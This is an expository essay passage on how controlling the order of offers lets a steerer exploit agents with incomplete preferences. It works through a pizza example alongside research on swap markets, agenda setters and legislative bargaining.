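Control over the order is worth money when other people care about the result. Suppose David and John have cheese, and the waiter will offer them pepperoni and anchovy once each, so they will keep whichever comes first. The anchovy supplier makes $3 on every pizza, and the pepperoni supplier makes $2. If the waiter auctions the first offer, the pepperoni supplier will drop out at $2, and the anchovy supplier will win for about that price. David and John pay nothing, but John gets 1 point from his dinner instead of the 3 he could have had.

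A supplier whose topping is undominated only needs to pay the waiter to offer it first. The mushroom supplier would also have to pay him not to offer pepperoni, because the pair would otherwise switch to it. A rule that the waiter must offer everything would therefore give the mushroom supplier no reason to bid, but it would not change the contest between pepperoni and anchovy.

David and John might bid too. In *Why Not Subagents?*, subagents can trade myopically but look ahead when they sign a contract beforehand. Such subagents could also see what the first offer is worth. Suppose the suppliers don't bid and each point is worth a dollar. Having his favourite topping offered first is worth $1 to David and $2 to John, so John wins the auction for about $1. The table compares this auction with a coin toss to decide which topping the waiter offers first.

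| | David's expected result | John's expected result | Waiter's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | $2.50 | $2.00 | $0 |
| Auction | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

John gets his favourite but pays so much for it that he does no better than with the coin toss. David loses 50 cents on average. The waiter gets a dollar, and he can do the same every evening. This isn't a money pump, because both men still end each evening better off than they were with cheese. But they are paying him only for the order in which he makes his offers. They would do better if John paid David 75 cents not to bid and gave the waiter a few cents to offer pepperoni first.

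Sellers in real markets also pay to come first. *Paying for prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) models a salesman who recommends whichever product earns him the biggest commission, so uninformed customers end up with the pricier one.

In *Prominence and consumer search*, Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou study a market in which every consumer visits the same firm first. If firms don't differ systematically in quality, this prominent firm charges less than its rivals, but making it prominent typically raises the industry's profits and leaves consumers worse off. But when some products are better than others, the firm with the best product has the most to gain from coming first, and consumers benefit if it does.

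Order matters in these models because consumers may never look at the later options, whereas David and John hear every offer and order matters because one of them refuses. The encouraging result about quality doesn't apply to them either. They disagree about whether pepperoni or anchovy is better, so the winning bid shows only which supplier makes more money. If they agreed, the order wouldn't affect their final pizza, and no supplier would need to pay to go first.

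People who understand preference gaps can also make money by helping the subagents. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that a third party could arrange a contract between them and take a share of the gains. When the waiter makes two random offers, for example, the contract to waive vetoes gains each man an average of one ninth of a point. At a dollar a point, the arranger could charge the two men up to 22 cents in total. The waiter's auction brings in a dollar, so selling priority may pay better than arranging the contract.

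### Planning a series of swaps

With open offers, a steerer never needs the agent to accept more than one trade. Steering a group of people who swap their own belongings can take much more planning. Gourvès, Lesca and Wilczynski study such a market in *Object Allocation via Swaps along a Social Network*. Each person holds one object and strictly ranks all the objects. Two people can swap if they know each other and each prefers the other's object. Everyone else keeps what they have, so each swap satisfies the unanimity rule for the whole group.

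One of their examples has a trader at the centre whom everyone else must deal with. Here is a version with four people.

| Person | Starts with | Would prefer, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | clock | chair, vase, lamp |
| Ivy | lamp | clock |
| Omar | vase | lamp |
| Tess | chair | vase, clock |

If the dealer swaps the clock for Tess's chair straight away, trading stops, because the dealer now has their favourite object and won't give it up. Ivy and Omar keep what they brought. If the dealer instead trades with Ivy, then Omar, then Tess, all four people get their favourite. In a version with a hundred people, the first order leaves 98 of them with what they started with, while the second gives everyone their favourite.

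Gourvès and colleagues therefore consider a coordinator who guides the swaps towards a result that no other reachable result dominates. *Maximum Votes Pareto-Efficient Allocations via Swaps on a Social Network*, by Li and Zheng, also studies how to direct the swaps in this market. A coordinator might instead want only to get a particular object to a friend.

Gourvès and colleagues asked how hard it is to tell whether any series of swaps can do that. They found an efficient method for markets with one central trader, like the dealer's. But they proved that the problem is *NP-complete* when the network can be any tree, a network with exactly one route between any two people. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe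 are hard.

In *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths*, Bentert, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved that the problem is still NP-complete when the network lets anyone swap with anyone, even if nobody has more than four objects on their list. A person's list contains their own object and everything they prefer to it. If every list has at most three objects, the problem can be solved in time proportional to the size of the network.

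The fourth object makes such a difference because it can give people more than one way to pass the target object along. Each of these people must prefer the target to what they have, and prefer something else to the target. If their list has only three objects, they must start with their own object, trade it for the target, and then trade the target for the one object they like more. The algorithm can therefore mostly follow a chain from one person to the next. With four objects, there may be several ways to take part, and which of these ways works can depend on swaps elsewhere in the market. Bentert and colleagues use this to build markets that encode logic puzzles, so that the target object can reach its destination exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

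The problem is easier when the traders stand in a line and can swap only with their neighbours. An object can't reverse direction, because nobody accepts something they have already traded away, and any two objects can pass each other at only one place. Bentert and colleagues use these facts to reduce the problem to a set of linked either-or choices, which computers can solve quickly. The time needed for n traders grows no faster than n⁴. Huang and Xiao (2019), in *Object Reachability via Swaps under Strict and Weak Preferences*, independently found an efficient method for the line.

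A steerer might instead want to reach a complete assignment, in which every person gets a particular object. *On Reachable Assignments in Cycles and Cliques* (Müller and Bentert, 2020) studies this version for traders in a ring and for markets where anyone may swap with anyone. In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of traders.

| Who can swap | One object to one person | A complete assignment |
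|---|---|---|
| Everyone with one central trader | fast | fast |
| Neighbours in a line | fast | fast |
| Neighbours in a ring | fast | fast |
| Neighbours in a tree | NP-complete | fast |
| Anyone with anyone | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In a tree, it is easier to plan the swaps when every object has a set destination than when only one does. There is only one route between any two people, so each object's destination fixes its whole route, and the steerer only has to check that people will agree to the swaps along the way. If only one object has a set destination, the steerer must also work out where all the others should go.

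Ties make the problem harder. Huang and Xiao proved that it becomes NP-hard even on a line, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, if people may rank objects as equal and will make any swap that leaves neither of them worse off. In *On Reachable Assignments under Dichotomous Preferences* (Ito, Kakimura and colleagues, 2022), people regard each object as either acceptable or unacceptable. If anyone may swap any acceptable object with anyone, deciding whether the group can reach a given assignment is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. An object can return to someone who gave it away, so a solution may need a very long series of swaps. The unanimity rule prevents such long series by requiring every trade to benefit someone.

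### What computational hardness protects

These results show that a broker shouldn't expect to have a quick method that works in every large market and finds a route to whatever object a client wants whenever one exists. The broker would also need to know everyone's rankings, which may be a bigger obstacle in practice than the computation.

However, NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and a steerer may never face one. In a small market, a computer can try every possible series of swaps. Even in a large one, the steerer may accept any of several profitable results, or may be able to choose which market to work in. The problem also becomes easy if the steerer can make everyone trade through a single dealer.

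Much of the difficulty also comes from the rule that people swap in pairs. If the steerer could propose one exchange involving everybody, it would be enough to check whether some assignment gives the friend the object and leaves nobody worse off. This is a matching problem, which computers can solve quickly. A committee like David and John is easier still to steer, because the waiter can offer his own favourite topping and see whether they accept.

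Computational hardness can also hinder the people a steerer might harm. Müller and Bentert report a proof by Abdallah Saffidine and Anaëlle Wilczynski that it is hard, in the worst case, for a trader to determine whether she is sure to end up with something at least as good as a particular object, whatever order the swaps happen in. A well-meaning coordinator also faces hard problems. Gourvès and colleagues showed that finding an undominated result among the reachable ones is NP-hard in general, and Huang and Xiao cite a proof that finding the reachable assignment that is best for the worst-off person is NP-hard too.

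Simple preferences give better protection. Suppose the objects are houses of different sizes, and each person has a favourite size and likes a house less the further it is from that size. These *single-peaked* preferences rule out the dealer's kind of mistake. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) proves that if people keep making beneficial swaps in pairs until none remain, they always reach an undominated allocation. A steerer who doesn't block any swaps can therefore affect who gets which house but can't leave the group with a result that everyone would agree to improve. The protection is incomplete because the group still can't reach some allocations that would be better for it than its starting point.

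### Whether immunity to money pumps is enough

In 2019, Wentworth wrote that an agent that refuses to trade in either direction "cannot necessarily be exploited". Wentworth and Lorell open *Why Not Subagents?* by withdrawing this claim, because the subagents could do better by signing a contract. Their objection is about waste, since the subagents could miss out on this gain without anyone else profiting. Somebody does profit in the waiter's auction and in Bob's trade with Alice, which gives another reason to doubt the original claim.

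The professor with cyclic preferences would be better off with immunity to money pumps. But Alice has that immunity, and Bob still takes the whole gain from their trade. Anyone who buys from a monopolist is in a similar position, however consistent their preferences are. If exploitation includes taking nearly all the benefit of a trade because the other person has no better choice, immunity to money pumps can't rule it out for any agent.

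When the waiter serves anchovy first, John still does better than he did with cheese, so he arguably has no complaint if the waiter owes him nothing and could have offered no pizza at all. He has a stronger complaint if the waiter is supposed to serve both men, because the natural comparison is then with an order the waiter chose without favouring either of them. Compared with a coin toss, selling first place to the anchovy supplier leaves John 1 point worse off on average. The same defence doesn't apply to David after the staged shortage, because he ends up with less than he already had.

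A single person's loss is harder to identify. If someone can't rank law against philosophy, a recruiter who steers them into law hasn't given them a career they consider worse. Raskoff (2022), in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, argues that such steering can still wrong them by violating their "formative autonomy", which people exercise when they decide how to weigh their values or what kind of person to be. They may drift through a legal career without deciding that it suits them. Or they may come to prefer law because they are used to it, which Raskoff considers arguably worse, since the recruiter has then in effect chosen their preferences.

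Raskoff is especially concerned with medical decisions, such as whether to continue chemotherapy that is unlikely to work or move to a hospice. But Raskoff accepts that not every violation of this kind is wrong overall. A doctor has to mention one option first, so some influence may be unavoidable. The doctor can still describe both options before asking for a decision, and can refuse payment from anyone who wants their option mentioned first.

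## What changes when subagents anticipate later offers

A myopic John accepts anchovy because he likes it better than cheese. If he knows the waiter may come back with pepperoni, he may do better to refuse the anchovy and wait. From here on, David and John look ahead, and each vetoes an offer if he expects to end up worse off if they accept it than if they refuse it.

### Refusing an improvement

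Suppose the pair hold cheese, sausage is off the menu, and the waiter offers anchovy. He will offer pepperoni next with probability r. If they accept the anchovy, David will veto the pepperoni and John will end with 1 point. If John vetoes the anchovy, they will both accept pepperoni if offered it, so John expects 3r points. He therefore vetoes the anchovy when r is greater than one third.

If pepperoni comes first and anchovy may follow, accepting the pepperoni gives David 2 points and refusing it gives him an expected 3r, so he vetoes when r is above two-thirds. He needs better odds than John because he has more to lose by waiting.

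Until now, a veto has always protected someone from a loss. This kind blocks a trade that would make both people better off. If anchovy comes first and r is 0.4, John's veto raises his expected score from 1 to 1.2 but cuts David's from 3 to 0.8. Six times in ten, the pepperoni never comes, and both are left with cheese and score nothing. Both would do better than this with an advance contract in which they take the anchovy and David promises to give it up if pepperoni arrives. David would then expect 2.6 points and John 1.8.

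Both can also lose on average. Suppose the waiter picks pepperoni or anchovy at random, and there is a 90% chance that he will return with a second random pick. If the first pick is anchovy, John refuses it because he expects 1.8 points from doing so. If it is pepperoni, David refuses it because he expects 2.25. They therefore always turn down the first offer, and 10% of the time they get no second one. David expects 2.25 points and John 1.8, compared with 2.5 and 2 if they had accepted the first offer.

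### When the pair know the order

Now suppose the waiter must offer each topping once and announces the sequence beforehand. The table compares the final pizzas of a myopic pair with those of a pair who look ahead.

| Order of offers | Myopic pair | Pair who look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | pepperoni | anchovy |
| mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | pepperoni | pepperoni |
| pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | pepperoni | anchovy |
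| pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | pepperoni | pepperoni |
| anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | anchovy | pepperoni |
| anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | anchovy | pepperoni |

A myopic pair end with anchovy when it is offered first, whereas a pair who look ahead end with it when it is offered last. If the order is mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy, a David who looks ahead refuses the first two toppings because John would veto a trade from either of them to anchovy. If the order is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, David accepts the pepperoni, because if he refused it, John would refuse the anchovy and wait for mushroom.

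Foresight therefore doesn't remove order dependence here. A waiter who wants to serve anchovy only has to move it from the start of the list to the end.

### A waiter who makes every offer

A waiter who can make any offer, as often as he likes, doesn't even need to do that. Suppose he wants to serve anchovy and has time for five more offers before the kitchen closes at ten.

The reasoning is easiest to follow backwards from the fifth and last offer. If the pair still hold cheese at that point, the waiter offers anchovy, and John accepts because 1 point is better than none. At the fourth offer, John knows that if he refuses anchovy, the waiter will only offer it again at the fifth. The same is true at every earlier offer. John gains nothing by refusing, because his chance of getting pepperoni is zero however long he waits.

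John could announce that he will refuse anchovy even at ten o'clock, but the waiter has no reason to believe him. By then, John would only lose a point by refusing. Foresight helps John only if chance, or somebody other than the waiter, determines the later offers.

### Agenda setters who adapt their proposals

Ali and colleagues extend this reasoning to committees that vote. In their main example, the voters rank four policies the way David, John and Ruth ranked the pizzas when they had a fresh anchovy pizza and the waiter wanted to get rid of a cold one. As before, a majority prefers mushroom to fresh anchovy, pepperoni to mushroom, and cold anchovy to pepperoni. A majority also prefers fresh anchovy to both pepperoni and cold anchovy, and mushroom to cold anchovy.

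The waiter's order of preference is cold anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, then fresh anchovy. He chooses each offer after seeing the previous vote. The table shows what the group will end up with, depending on what they hold and how many offers he has left.

| Pizza they hold | One offer left | Two offers left | Three offers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh anchovy | mushroom | pepperoni | cold anchovy |
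| Mushroom | pepperoni | cold anchovy | cold anchovy |
| Pepperoni | cold anchovy | cold anchovy | cold anchovy |

With one offer left, the waiter proposes his favourite among the pizzas that a majority prefers to the present one. Working backwards gives the other columns. Suppose the three hold fresh anchovy, and the waiter has three offers left and proposes mushroom. If they accept, they will have mushroom with two offers left and will end with cold anchovy. If they refuse, they will still have fresh anchovy with two offers left and will end with pepperoni. David and Ruth prefer cold anchovy to pepperoni, so they vote for mushroom, even though it is David's least favourite pizza.

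All three finish with a pizza they like less than the one they started with, just as they did when they were myopic. Earlier research had suggested that foresight would protect them better. Ali and colleagues cite a 1984 result by the political scientists Shepsle and Weingast about setters who must fix their list of proposals in advance. The waiter's best fixed list is pepperoni followed by mushroom. The group would accept the pepperoni, because refusing it would leave them with mushroom, and he could not move them any further than pepperoni. He reaches the cold anchovy only because he can adapt each offer to the previous vote.

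### The manipulability condition

The setter's success depends on manipulability, the condition that she can always find a change that she and a majority both want until she has her favourite. Let f(x) be the setter's favourite among x itself and all the policies that a majority prefers to x. Ali and colleagues prove that if she starts from policy x₀ and has T proposals, the final policy is

fᵀ(x₀),

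which means f applied T times. Each application gives the setter something she likes better, until she reaches a policy that she can't improve on. If there are n policies, that takes at most n − 1 steps.

The main theorem follows from this. When there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, a setter with at least n − 1 proposals gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the preferences are manipulable. If they aren't, there is some policy other than her favourite that she can't improve on, and she will be stuck if she starts there. For example, if David came to rank pepperoni just above cold anchovy, he and John would vote against replacing pepperoni with cold anchovy. The waiter would then get no further than pepperoni, however many offers he made.

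Ali and colleagues consider voters who each have an ideal policy and dislike a policy more the further it is from that ideal. When policies have three or more dimensions, such as a tax rate, a spending level and a retirement age, the voters' preferences are almost always manipulable. The setter can then get her ideal policy even if the voters nearly agree with one another and her ideal is far from all of theirs. With one or two dimensions, preferences are often not manipulable, so she may benefit from reopening a third issue that was already settled the way she wanted.

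### Why a veto makes the starting state matter

Being able to move money between people makes preferences manipulable not only under majority rule but under every rule that Ali and colleagues call "veto-proof", meaning that no single voter's support is essential. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, and voters settle ties consistently, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point within

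n / (n − q)

rounds, rounded up. With nine voters, she needs three rounds if six votes are enough and nine rounds if she needs eight votes. In each round she can take the shares of n − q people, whose votes she doesn't need.

Unanimity falls outside this result because n − q is then zero. She can't take anyone's share, however many rounds she has.

The formula with f still works under unanimity if f(x) is the setter's favourite among x and the policies that every member prefers to x. But applying f a second time changes nothing, because a unanimity committee would accept in one step anything it would accept in several. The setter therefore gains nothing from being able to make more than one offer.

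So the starting state limits what the waiter can do, whether or not David and John look ahead. For example, if they already hold pepperoni or anchovy, he can't move them. But a veto protects only what people already have and doesn't entitle them to a share of anything new, as Alice found when Bob made all the offers.

### Without a deadline

The waiter's last offer is powerful because everyone knows that no other offer will follow it. Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, find that an agenda setter is weaker when she can keep reopening the question with no fixed last round.

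An earlier version, Diermeier and Fong (2010), explains why with an example. Three legislators divide $10 by majority vote, and only one, the setter, makes proposals. At the start, the setter has $3, the second legislator has $3 and the third has $4. If the setter could make only one proposal, she would keep $7, leave the second legislator $3 and give the third nothing. The second would be no worse off and would let the proposal pass.

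If the setter can make another proposal, the third legislator, with nothing left to lose, would not oppose one that gives the setter all ten dollars. The second legislator would then lose their $3. To prevent this, the second rejects any proposal that leaves the third with less than $3, and the setter ends with $4 while the others get $3 each. She gains $1 instead of $4, so she would prefer to give up her power to make another proposal.

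*Bargaining over an Endogenous Agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) also analyses talks without a deadline, which end only when nobody who can make proposals is able or willing to change the current policy. Ali and colleagues apply a version of these rules to their four policies. In the restaurant, a waiter who starts from fresh anchovy would then get only as far as mushroom. If the three moved on to pepperoni, he would offer cold anchovy next, and David and Ruth would accept it. John and Ruth prefer mushroom to cold anchovy, so they would vote against pepperoni. With a deadline, the waiter could save pepperoni for his last offer, when everyone would know that he couldn't replace it.

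Ali and colleagues prove that, with finitely many policies and no ties, a setter never does worse with more rounds if their number is limited, but never does better with unlimited rounds than with one. They point out that she may therefore want to create a deadline, for instance by stirring up a crisis.

Dropping the deadline doesn't help David and John, though. The setter is weaker without a deadline because voters fear what will follow an attractive proposal. Under unanimity, members don't have this fear because each can veto any later change they would regret. The waiter can immediately offer his favourite of the toppings that both prefer to cheese, then stop, because he won't want to change it afterwards.

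Who else can propose matters more. In an example from Anesi and Seidmann, two people must agree on how to divide a pie and get nothing until they do. In each round, one proposes and then the other does. The person who proposes last takes the whole pie, because if that proposal fails, the talks end and both get nothing. If David and John took turns proposing like this, with John going last, John would propose pepperoni and David would accept it. Anesi and Seidmann show that when nobody is indifferent between any two policies, a committee chair who makes proposals and sets the order can't do better than to go last.

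Both models without a deadline assume that people respond only to the current policy and proposal, and to who has yet to act in the round. This rules out strategies such as John refusing anchovy every evening until the waiter stops offering it.

### Holding out

John can make his refusal believable by giving himself a reason to stick to it. Suppose each point is worth a dollar and he bets a friend $5 that he won't eat anchovy tonight. Anchovy is now worse for him than cheese, so a waiter who would rather serve pepperoni than nothing will offer pepperoni. The bet costs John nothing if it works. But if the kitchen has only anchovy left, the pair will keep their cheese. If David makes a similar bet about pepperoni, the waiter can serve them only mushroom, which both rank below pepperoni.

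Holding out can also make a committee slow to respond when circumstances change. Suppose David and John have a standing order for pepperoni, and one evening John has a craving that makes anchovy worth 4 points to him. Switching would give each of them an extra point that night, but David would then refuse to switch back, so John would lose 2 points every evening after that. If John looks ahead, he refuses the switch, and he and David both miss that night's gain. If he is myopic, he accepts and later regrets it.

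Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, find the same problem in legislatures where each agreement stays in force until both sides agree to change it. For instance, both parties may want more public spending in a recession, but fiscal conservatives may block it because they expect their opponents to veto cuts once the economy recovers. In the model, two players choose repeatedly between two policies while their preferences fluctuate. Each player votes for the policy they would like as the status quo unless the immediate gain from the other one is large enough. These votes cause more disagreement, so the status quo lasts longer, which gives both players more reason to vote this way. If they are patient enough, they may never agree to a change. Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that this can happen even when the players' preferences are almost the same.

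The problem gets worse as a decision requires more people's consent, and it disappears under simple majority rule, where one pivotal voter can always change the policy back. Dziuda and Loeper recommend *sunset clauses*, which make a policy expire on a set date. If David and John agreed that their order would return to pepperoni the next day, John could safely agree to anchovy for one evening. But changes they wanted to keep would also expire unless they agreed to them again.

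### Seeing every offer first

The pair can ask the waiter for the full list before they accept anything, instead of guessing what will come. They can then rule out mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni, and toss a coin between pepperoni and anchovy. If the waiter would otherwise steer them to anchovy, this raises John's expected score from 1 to 2 and lowers David's from 3 to 2.5, so David has no reason to join in the request if he knows what the waiter wants.

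The list has to replace the sequence of offers, because if the waiter shows the pair the list but still offers each topping once in an order he chooses, he can put anchovy last. He can also leave pepperoni off the list, so the pair need either a rule that makes him list every available topping or a look inside the kitchen to see what is available.

Waiting for the list is risky when offers can expire. If there is a one-in-five chance that the kitchen runs out of both toppings while they wait, David's expected score falls to 2 and John's to 1.6. John still does better than he would with a waiter who steers them to anchovy, but both do worse than if they had accepted the first offer from a waiter with no plan.

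Seeing random offers in advance doesn't help on average. If the waiter makes two random open offers from the three toppings, a pair who see both first and toss a coin whenever they disagree expect 19/9 points each, the same as a myopic pair with vetoes. The contract to waive vetoes does better, but only if the pair sign it before they know the offers.

### Randomising the order

Drawing lots for the order of the offers takes that choice away from the waiter without making the pair wait for a list. A pair who look ahead end with anchovy when it comes last, while a myopic pair end with it when it comes first, so the odds are the same for both. As with the coin toss, David is worse off under this method if the waiter would have served anchovy anyway.

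People have a reason to hold out for something better only if the draw stays unpredictable. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, by Ali, Bernheim and Fan, studies legislatures in which the right to make proposals passes from one member to another. If members can rule out enough of the possible proposers one round ahead, the first proposer gets the whole surplus, however patient the others are. Similarly, if John learns that the next draw will be the last and can't be pepperoni, he has no reason to refuse anchovy now.

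However, an unpredictable later draw also tempts people to refuse good offers. David and John, for example, turned down every first offer and went without one time in ten. They can avoid this by holding a single draw between pepperoni and anchovy. Both will accept the result because no later offer will come, provided the waiter can't draw again when he dislikes the result.
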